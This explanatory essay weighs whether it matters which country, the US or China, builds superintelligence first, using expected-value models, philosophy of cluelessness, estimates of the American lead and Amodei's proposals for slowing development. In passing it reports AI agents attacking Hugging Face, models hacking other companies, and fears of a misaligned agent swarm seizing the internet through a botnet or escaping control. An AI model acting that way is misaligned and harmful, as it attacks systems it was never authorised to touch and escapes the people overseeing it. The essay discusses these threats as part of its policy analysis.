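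How generously the winner shares its wealth might matter less than either side assumes. If superintelligence made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. A selfish elite in either country could keep 99 percent and still make everyone else comfortable. But the elite would have to be willing to share even that 1 percent, and people no longer needed as workers or soldiers would have little power to force it to.

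### Futures worse than extinction

Unlike the futures discussed so far, some could be worth less than 0, because many people would consider them worse than extinction. For example, a ruler might keep his enemies alive to punish them, or an economy might run on billions of digital minds that suffer and can't stop working.

If V is negative, greater safety lowers the expected value, because humanity is more likely to survive into a future worse than extinction. Suppose V is 0.5 for US-first and −0.2 for China-first. With a 50 percent risk of extinction, China-first is worth 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1. If Chinese developers become more careful and cut the risk to 10 percent, it is worth 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18. No improvement in Chinese safety could then make China-first the better choice.

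An ordinary future under the party would probably not be that bad. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, China had the highest share of people who said they were happy. Censorship and an online sample make that result doubtful, but few people would say that life in China today is worse than no life at all. V could be negative on average only if there were some chance of a future far worse than today's China.

Even a tiny chance could be enough, depending on how bad the worst futures are. Suppose one of them scores −100, making it as bad as a hundred good futures are good. All other futures score 1 if the US is first and 0.6 if China is, as before. A 1 percent chance of the worst future in both cases lowers V to −0.01 for US-first and about −0.41 for China-first. The gap is still about 0.4, but someone who believed these numbers would have to consider extinction slightly better than even the US-first future.

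A small difference in the chance of the worst future can decide the comparison. A 0.4 percent chance of it under US-first, and none under China-first, would cancel America's entire advantage. But if the worst future scores only −1, the same 0.4 percent lowers the American V by just 0.008. Much therefore depends on whether extreme suffering can be many times worse than happiness is good, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

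The risk could be greater under China, because a single cruel ruler might be enough to bring about such a future and China is closer to having a single ruler. But an American who seized power in a coup would be just as unchecked, and people willing to stage coups are probably no kinder than most.

Public attitudes to punishment provide a little evidence. Researchers asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, or whether hell should exist. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently supported such ideas, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Support was high in both countries, and the difference is small for an online survey in which the researchers had to discard nearly two thirds of the responses. Ordinary people's views would also matter less than the ruler's.

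Some of the worst possibilities have little to do with nationality. Two superintelligences with hostile owners might threaten to torture people, or simulated people, to win concessions. That danger comes from conflict between superintelligences, which could happen whichever country was first. The treatment of digital minds would depend on whether anyone cared about them. Westerners seem somewhat more likely to care, but a private company might have a strong financial reason not to examine their treatment closely.

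On balance, the risk is probably a little higher if China builds superintelligence first, mainly because of the concentration of power. Nobody knows whether the difference is 0.1 percentage points (0.3 percent instead of 0.2) or a hundred times smaller. On the scale where the worst futures score −100, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.1 to America's advantage.

### Better for whom?

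Americans might expect to do much better if their own country is first, and Chinese people might expect the same of theirs. Here is an invented example of how their views could combine:

| | Share of world population | Value of US-first | Value of China-first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chinese citizens | 17% | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Everyone else | 79% | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
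| All people, weighted equally | 100% | 0.81 | 0.73 | +0.08 |

An American who counts only Americans sees a gap between the two futures six times as large as an impartial observer does. If the United States is first, each American gains a lot and each Chinese citizen loses a little, but there are four times as many Chinese, so the total gain and loss almost cancel. The impartial observer's result therefore depends mostly on how people in other countries fare. If those people were instead better off by 0.1 under China-first, the impartial observer would prefer that China be first.

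Recent surveys suggest that these people don't see America as the obvious choice. In more than 130 countries that Gallup surveyed in 2025, median approval was 36 percent for China's leadership and 31 percent for America's, China's largest lead in nearly 20 years. Median disapproval was 37 percent for China and a record 48 percent for the United States. Gallup finished the survey before the war with Iran began. Pew Research Center found that people in most of the 36 countries it surveyed now view China more positively than the United States. In interviews between February and May 2026, a median of 23 percent across those countries had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs.

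Opinions like these can change quickly. When Joe Biden was president, people in most of the countries Pew surveyed had more confidence in him than in Xi. People can also dislike how Washington behaves now without wanting Beijing to control a superintelligence. They judge the United States by wars and tariffs that affect them, while few people outside Asia have much experience of Chinese power. The polls are reasonable evidence that foreigners would not feel safe under either country.

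One argument for foreigners to prefer the United States is that, if a superintelligence serves one nation's interests, they should want that nation to be one they can join. More than 800,000 people became American citizens in the 2024 fiscal year, while China's 2010 census counted only 1,448 naturalised citizens in total.

This argument would be more convincing if the superintelligence served the whole nation rather than a president or a company. Even a country that admits a million people a year excludes nearly everyone else in the world, and Americans are currently arguing about whether to admit so many. Someone in a country far from both is also more likely to have been bombed by the United States than by China, so foreign policy may be a better guide than citizenship law to how each would treat them.

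Chinese citizens don't all have the same interests either. A Uyghur in a prison camp might hope that an American superintelligence would bring down the party. An office worker in Shanghai might dislike the party too, but fear the war or chaos that could follow. Her preference would depend partly on whether Washington cared about her, and Bessent's argument for winning gives her little reason to think it would.

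An impartial observer would also count people who haven't been born yet. If there are trillions of them, each country's share of today's population hardly matters, and it matters more whether those in power leave later generations free to change their minds. The Australian writer still preferred the United States on these grounds, but worried that having American friends had biased the comparison. Some people doubt that anyone can rank futures so distant. One reader was torn but leaned slightly towards a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, despite their own family's history with it, and considered both futures extremely risky.

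## Can a person have no preference without being indifferent?

Someone who can't rank the two futures may believe they are indifferent between them. A small change to one future can show whether they really judge the two to be equal.

### A test for indifference

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but the person might well still be torn. In that case, the original careers weren't equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang called this the "Small Improvement Argument", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

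The same test works for superintelligence. Suppose a person thinks the risk of extinction is 50 percent whichever country builds it first, and says it makes no difference who wins. Now suppose the risk under China-first falls to 49.9 percent and nothing else changes. With about eight billion people alive, this saves eight million lives on average, so the change is large enough to matter. If the person really thought the two futures were equal, they should now want China to be first. If the risk under US-first had fallen instead, they should want the United States to be first.

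Many people who say they don't care who wins would probably refuse to take a side in either case, because they can't rank the futures. Someone who still wants the United States to be first after the Chinese risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point preferred the United States all along, and that preference mattered more to them than the reduction in risk.

Philosophers disagree about why people can't rank such options. Some think there is a correct ranking but we don't know enough to see it. Others think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some comparisons have no definite answer. Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. With superintelligence, much of the difficulty must come from ignorance, since nobody knows how the two futures would turn out, and the choice would be easier for someone who did.

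Someone who can't rank two futures shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. Suppose such a person trades a future where the US builds superintelligence first, with a 50 percent risk of extinction, for one where China does, with a 50.1 percent risk. They then trade that for a future where the US is first, with a 50.2 percent risk. Neither trade looks like a mistake, because each is between futures they can't rank. But the US is first again, and there are 16 million more expected deaths than at the start. To avoid this, they have to remember what they gave up and refuse a worse version of it.

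### Uncertainty about which country is riskier

Many people feel that no single probability describes what they know about the risk of extinction. Philosophers represent this with imprecise probabilities, the set of all probability assignments the person finds reasonable. Under a common rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment in the set. If each option has the higher expected value under some assignments, the person prefers neither but doesn't consider them equal.

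Here are four assignments, with the usual values given survival of 1 for US-first and 0.6 for China-first:

| Extinction risk if US is first | Extinction risk if China is first | Expected value of US-first | Expected value of China-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Someone who finds only the top three rows reasonable has almost no idea how dangerous superintelligence is, but thinks it is equally dangerous whoever builds it. US-first has the higher value in each of those rows, so this person should prefer it. The range for US-first (0.10 to 0.90) overlaps the range for China-first (0.06 to 0.54), but that doesn't matter, because if alignment is hard enough to make US-first worth only 0.10, China-first is worth only 0.06.

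The bottom row adds the possibility that Chinese developers are much safer. China-first is ahead there by 0.02, so a person who finds all four rows reasonable has no preference. But they aren't indifferent, because a slight improvement to one option doesn't make them prefer it. Lowering the Chinese risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds only 0.0006 to China-first in each row, and neither option is then ahead in all four. If the American risk fell by three percentage points in every row, US-first would be worth 0.43 in the bottom row and would be ahead in all four, so they would prefer it.

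Doubts about the value gap can have the same effect. If a person finds it reasonable to think that people would be better off under a Chinese superintelligence, then US-first is no longer better under every assignment, even when the risks are equal.

### Cluelessness

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why some kinds of ignorance cancel out and others don't. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds and so change which children they conceive. One of those children could become a dictator, but walking past the woman could equally have led to one, so these possibilities cancel out and you can ignore them.

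Her harder case is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

Deciding which country is riskier raises the same problem. American companies test their models more, and their employees can talk to journalists. The Chinese Communist Party fears rivals to its power and can stop a private company quickly. There is no agreed way to weigh these safeguards against each other.

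Greaves compares cluelessness with the case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people in its position would pick one at random and feel fine. A donor who is clueless about bed nets feels uneasy either way, which suggests that they don't see the options as equal. But Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. She points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can involve the same kind of uncertainty, and most people still make these decisions.

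Anthony DiGiovanni took the idea much further in a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He argued that we have thought of many consequences of our actions only vaguely, or not at all. He concluded that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on the grounds that its total consequences, for everyone and for all time, are better. DiGiovanni (2026) answers many of the objections in a summary also called *Cluelessness*.

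One of DiGiovanni's examples is the race with China, and his essay links to the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. People who wanted to help the United States win already knew that helping could make the race more dangerous. As they became less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one, the expected benefit shrank, and the danger might now outweigh it. DiGiovanni thinks there are probably other considerations we haven't discovered that would reverse our judgments in the same way.

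That example is about helping the United States, and someone could accept it and still think it would be a better outcome if the United States built superintelligence first. But DiGiovanni thinks we also know too little to compare the outcomes themselves.

If he is right, the same ignorance undermines the impartial case for preventing extinction. He accepts this, and says people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. So it would be inconsistent to dismiss a preference for the US because of cluelessness and then campaign against extinction for the sake of everyone who might live.

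His argument remains controversial. In *Announcing* (June 2026), Tremlett and Aldred invited critics to refute it and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry.

### Does a person still need a best guess?

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks we should weigh everything we know and settle on a single best guess, while admitting that the guess is very uncertain. He objects that if every assignment has to agree, a single one can block a comparison. In the table, US-first is better in three rows, by as much as 0.36, and China-first is better in one, by 0.02. If the top three rows are equally likely, a person would have to be about 91 percent sure of the bottom row for China-first to have the higher expected value. Hardly anyone who finds all four rows reasonable is that sure of the bottom one.

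Lewis supports his view with his forecasting record. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10 percent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018. No country did. Someone who thought any probability from 5 to 70 percent was reasonable couldn't have said whether to accept an even bet against a referendum, and would have missed a profitable bet. Across many questions, Lewis's average error score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the typical forecaster on the same questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.5.

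So quick guesses about politics do contain information. It is less clear that guesses about superintelligence do, because nobody has built it and forecasters have had no chance to learn from their mistakes. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an earlier essay by DiGiovanni, argues that success at forecasting geopolitics doesn't settle how precise our probabilities should be in unfamiliar areas. It adds that the number a person gives when forced to answer needn't be what they believe.

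It can also be hard to say how likely each assignment is. Suppose the bottom row of the table instead put the risk at 90 percent if the United States is first and 50 percent if China is. China-first is then better by 0.2 in that row, which is also the average American advantage in the other three. The best guess now depends on whether the person gives the new row more or less than a 50 percent chance. If they can't say whether it deserves 40 percent or 60, they still can't say which country would be better.

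Defenders of a slight preference for the US can reply that a weak reason is still a reason. If you think either of two closed crates is equally likely to be heavier, and someone adds a pebble to the left one, you should then bet on the left one. DiGiovanni would say that when your evidence about the crates conflicts and you have no way to decide how much each piece should count, you have no grounds for starting at 50 percent, so the pebble doesn't settle which crate to bet on.

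But if you have to bet, and both bets cost the same, DiGiovanni doesn't object to your choosing the left crate. He and Lewis disagree in practice only when following the weak reason means giving something up. Lewis would pay a little extra to bet on the left crate, whereas DiGiovanni sees no impartial reason to pay anything extra.

Lewis also thinks it matters how easily a guess could change. A person might put the risk at 50 percent for both countries and admit that a month of research could move either figure by 20 points. They have a best guess and prefer that the US build superintelligence first, but they should do the research before spending much to act on that preference. For example, if outside evaluators got the kind of access to DeepSeek that they now have to Anthropic, their findings could greatly change the comparison.

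### Is a small US preference just national bias?

Some people suspect that Americans want their own country to win and look for reasons afterwards. In an online discussion in October 2025, one participant said that in one setting people worried mainly that a Chinese win would make an AI takeover more likely, and in another the same people worried mainly that Chinese values would make the future worse. The participant guessed that such people usually had some other reason, and offered whichever justification they thought would best convince their listener.

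This is one person's recollection, and someone else in the discussion said it didn't match their experience. People can also have more than one reason. Another participant, for example, attributed perhaps two fifths of the harm from a Chinese win to a higher risk of takeover and three fifths to a worse future. Someone who weighs the two about equally could honestly emphasise either. But if people keep changing their main reason to suit their audience, it's less likely that any of those reasons led them to their view.

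The essay that doubted China would try to conquer the world makes a different accusation, that Americans project their own ambitions onto China. It says the United States has more than 700 military bases abroad, while China has one, in Djibouti. It also quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas China "does not proselytize". On this view, some Americans who say they fear conquest may really mind that a Chinese superintelligence would stop them from overthrowing the Communist Party.

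The essay overstates its case. It claims that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, but readers pointed out that a Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. The essay also admits that a European in 1895 would have been wrong to dismiss the United States for having a tiny army and having barely left its own continent.

Bias can also affect which facts people choose to count. One reader of the essay wanted to compare the two countries by objective numbers and chose imprisonment rates and deaths in foreign wars. The United States does worse on both. Another reader proposed counting legal opposition parties instead. The first reader later conceded that imprisonment was a weaker measure than they had thought.

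An American's preference for US-first can be biased and still be right. A mother who says her son is the best chess player in his class is biased, but he may be. Her bias is a reason to give her opinion less weight and look at his results. Suppose 90 percent of Americans would prefer US-first if it really were better, and 80 percent would prefer it even if it were worse. Someone who is 50 percent confident that US-first is better, and then learns that an American prefers it, should move only to about 53 percent. A Chinese person's preference for China-first may be just as uninformative.

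People in other countries don't need to trust the person making an argument if they can check it themselves. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one defender of the United States mentioned that Americans smile a lot and give to charity. Another asked whether any Chinese company had published a plan for aligning superintelligence as detailed as those from the leading American companies. A Kenyan could look up the answer and decide how much it matters.

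Americans can also test themselves by swapping the countries. Someone who gives American companies credit for disclosing that their models had hacked other companies could ask whether they would have given Chinese companies the same credit. If they would have called the disclosure proof of Chinese recklessness, they should adjust their estimate of the risks.

Bias is a bigger problem for a small preference than for a large one. If a person estimates the advantage of US-first at 0.4 and suspects that patriotism added 0.1, they should still prefer US-first by 0.3. But if they estimate it at 0.02 and patriotism could have added between 0 and 0.05, the true figure could be from −0.03 to 0.02, and they may no longer be able to say which country they prefer.

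## Does the length of the lead matter more than which country holds it?

The United States is ahead, so most of what Washington or an American company can do, such as blocking chip sales or guarding a model's weights, changes the size of the American lead rather than which country is ahead. Someone unsure which country they would prefer may still care whether that lead is three months or nine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and that the risk of extinction is 50 percent whoever does. With the usual values of 1 for survival if the United States is first and 0.6 if China is, US-first is better by 0.2. A policy that raises America's chance of being first to 95 percent is worth 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Now suppose the policy also lengthens the American lead by three months, and each month of safety work lowers the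 risk by two percentage points. The extra months are worth almost 0.06 if American developers spend them on safety, but they add no safety if developers use them to make the model more powerful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and that the greatest danger is a tight race in which each side abandons caution for fear of the other. An American developer with a long lead could use the extra time for safety work without China's agreement, whereas a treaty works only if China signs it and lets outsiders check that it complies.

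A Chinese developer with a comfortable lead could also use it for safety work. If the risk starts at 90 percent, an American win by a few days, with no time for safety work, is worth 0.1. A Chinese win after nine months of safety work carries a 72 percent risk and is worth 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.17. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the American win is worth 0.5 and the Chinese win 0.41. So the length of the lead can matter more than who holds it, but mainly to people who think the risk is high, and only if they trust a Chinese developer to use the time well.

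### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Dario Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons to slow down now. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been doing much more of the work of building the next AI, which he fears could outpace people's ability to control it. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

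Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time had little ability to deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models. If a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels, and they spent it on alignment research, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

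His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

American companies could not slow down as much as they liked, though. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's rule that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead, which Amodei and Bessent agree would be gravely dangerous. Amodei expects those projects to run "the alignment risks that US companies are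 carefully preventing", and says that even if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks China getting there first would be worse on both p and V.

Shultz replies that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Shultz also argues that American companies clearly aren't preventing misalignment, since their own researchers are speaking out. The safety records of American and Chinese developers support Amodei's first claim only weakly. Without that claim, his case against a Chinese lead depends mostly on his military claim.

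Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. He asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and remote use of data centres abroad. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he wrote that the United States would widen its lead significantly over the next three to five years if it did this well.

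His plan needs a longer lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports his estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He hopes for an extra year or two, but by his own rule the labs could slow down by a year at most. The rest would have to come from export controls or an agreement with Beijing.

### Would Anthropic stop?

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. It proposes a law that would let officials block the training of a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh says the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has started with 14 days.

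Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay is meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company's nearest rival is therefore usually another American company. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, it can't use a nine-month American lead over China for safety work unless OpenAI slows down too.

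In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken at face value, this means that if nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic would not build it merely to keep China from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, and say that nobody can build it safely today. But Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and Anthropic has already given up its promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei has to believe good practice can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Someone who has to believe this may be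 slow to notice evidence against it.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap using benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. He put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, the only area it examined in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

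Estimates like these usually measure how long ago the leading models reached the follower's current score. The lag depends heavily on the test, and is about twice as long in cybersecurity as on general benchmarks. The estimates also compare open models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States, and leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can block misuse more reliably, so the American lead in unreleased models may be longer than the lead in public ones. Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

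The lead looks longer when measured by computing power. Scott Alexander wrote in November 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much capacity as China if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued at the usual rate. The much higher figure from Coons's office dates from the same month as Alexander's, so people evidently measure computing power differently.

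| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Bessent, April 2026 | The two countries' AI, no method given | 3 to 6 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American labs and China, his own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
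| Alexander, November 2025 | Total computing power | 10 times, or 1 to 2 years |

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. Chinese engineers might be getting more out of each chip, but Alexander found no strong evidence of this in the DeepSeek and Kimi models of the time. He thought a more important reason was that most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen.

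### What safety rules cost

Politicians and lobbyists often say that regulation would let China win the race. Lawfare quotes the head of a technology trade group who cited the race to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would get ahead if the United States slowed down.

Alexander estimated the cost of the rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main bills of 2025 asked the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 would probably cost. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delay would cost more, and suggested 1 percent. He added another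 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An American model that could have been ten times the size of China's best would then be about 9.8 times the size.

If ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, and every doubling adds as much time as the last, losing 2 percent of its computing power sets the United States back three to six days.

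Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 percent to the cost of training would cut a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold and cause a delay of five to ten months. So his estimate of 1 to 2 percent is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would lose the race, but it doesn't cover every law someone might propose.

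Selling chips to China would shorten the lead far more. The Institute for Progress calculated that one plan discussed in 2025 would have cut the American advantage to about twofold. If the advantage started at tenfold, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months on the same conversion. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic described America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have also worked to loosen the controls on chips.

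Unlike the bills Alexander had in mind, pacing delays development directly. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months, and nearly half the lead on Raschka's three-month figure. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would set researchers back by less than that, since they could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, which could win back some of the time.

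Some precautions also lengthen the lead. California's law makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and the defences that stop a misaligned model from escaping also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A longer lead lowers the risk only if the leader slows down, and Trump has ruled that out. People who want to win for military reasons also want to use the lead to gain dominance, and they can't use the same months for safety. If American developers spend all of a nine-month lead on safety, China builds its own superintelligence at about the same time as they do, and Bessent doesn't get the strategic advantage he wants.

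Companies might slow down voluntarily. On the day Amodei published his sequel, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training in September of its most capable models. Its leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they proposed no enforcement and no role for government.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains why a voluntary slowdown is fragile. The companies haven't agreed on whether to limit models' abilities, the computing power used for research, or something else. They also lack reliable ways to check on one another, although nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for such tools. The president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that coordinate. Leicht thinks that if one major developer refuses to join, the danger is almost as great as before.

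So counting every month of lead as a month of safety work would be too optimistic. If developers spend only a third of their lead on safety, lengthening it from three months to nine adds two months of safety work instead of six. In the earlier example, that lowers the risk of extinction by 4 percentage points rather than 12.

### Could a long lead be dangerous?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that a very large American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips on which the American lead depends, so a war there could destroy that lead.

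*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as aggression and responds, and both end up less safe. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* describes a scenario with the roles reversed, in which China's public models are about six months ahead of America's, the few remaining informants report rumours of much better ones, and Beijing refuses to discuss AI governance. Americans who would want Washington to respond to that should expect officials in Beijing to feel the same way about an American lead.

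Beijing would attack for this reason only if it believed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive. A country that doubted both could tolerate being a year behind, but it might panic at three months if it came to believe them. What American leaders say about the lead may therefore matter as much as its length. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead could well persuade Chinese officials that they must not come second.

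Efforts to widen the lead could also make China less willing to cooperate. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. But Bessent thinks China talks about guardrails only because the United States is ahead. Export controls haven't prevented modest cooperation, since they were still in place when the two governments agreed at the September summit on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to slow down would require much more of China than the hotline does.

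### A lead in what?

Bauschard also thinks Amodei never explains what it means to lead. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a better model still has to find minerals, build factories and train soldiers before it has a fleet of drones. He argues that what matters is a particular ability that one side has and the other can't counter.

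This is a fair criticism of the military argument, but it affects the safety argument less. The time a leading developer can spend on safety depends on how soon a rival could build superintelligence, and more factory robots wouldn't help the rival build it much sooner. The gap between the best models, including secret ones, is therefore roughly the right measure for safety.

Bauschard's list of China's industrial strengths gives some support to Amodei on the military side. China already makes most of the world's consumer drones. It could probably turn a better model into weapons faster than the United States could, so a six-month Chinese lead might be more dangerous than an American one of the same length.

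Bauschard sees another contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but then treats China's AI as a weapon that China controls. But Amodei considers both the case where the Chinese projects lose control of their AI and the case where they keep control and use it.

### If China is copying American models

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed if the Americans slowed down. But they might slow down too if much of their progress comes from copying the Americans. *America First* cites independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to a release by the Chinese company Moonshot. The paper suggests that if American labs coordinated to slow down, progress on open models elsewhere would probably slow too, but describes this as speculation.

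Suppose China is nine months behind and gets two thirds of its progress from American models, and the Americans stop improving theirs. If Chinese developers can still copy the existing models, they catch up in nine months. After that they have nothing better to copy, so they advance at a third of their old speed, and nine months later they are three months ahead. If the Americans instead keep their newest models private and nobody steals them, the Chinese slow down from the start and take 27 months to catch up. That would allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

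Keeping models secret doesn't help if the company keeps improving them internally, because the dangerous work continues at full speed. China may also depend on copying less than Americans think. Its commerce ministry says the accusation of large-scale distillation has no basis in fact or law. According to Global Times, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, credits China's culture of open collaboration and thinks its developers could catch up this year.

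### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Beijing rejected Amodei's first essay, which the foreign ministry called fearmongering. The commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But a government can refuse to slow down without racing towards superintelligence.

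*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. US leaders think the first country to build superintelligence will win. Chinese leaders have seen no sign yet that their country's AI is about to start improving itself without human direction, so they regard runaway AI as an American problem and say the Americans are welcome to slow down.

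Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need ten years to catch up in making chips, and until then it accepts being a year or two behind in models. Meanwhile it puts AI into robots, drones and factories faster than America does. Alexander takes this as evidence that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would be much more frightened of being a year behind.

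Official plans fit this description. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices are 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, released that October, also emphasise applying AI across the economy. These documents measure success by how widely people use AI and set no date for superintelligence, though a secret project would not appear in them.

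Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. Alexander names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as a notable exception to Chinese scepticism. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Their companies have far fewer chips than their American rivals, but the government might give them more if it changed its mind.

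If China isn't racing, the American lead is longer than the benchmarks suggest, because a country three months behind on today's models may have no plan to take the last steps to superintelligence. The United States could then slow down by more than Amodei's rule allows. But relying on this is risky. Aschenbrenner warned that China could become competitive once its leaders recognised the technology's importance, and Americans might not know when that had happened. On the other hand, Singer thinks Beijing probably rejects pacing because of its rivalry with Washington, and may reconsider as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

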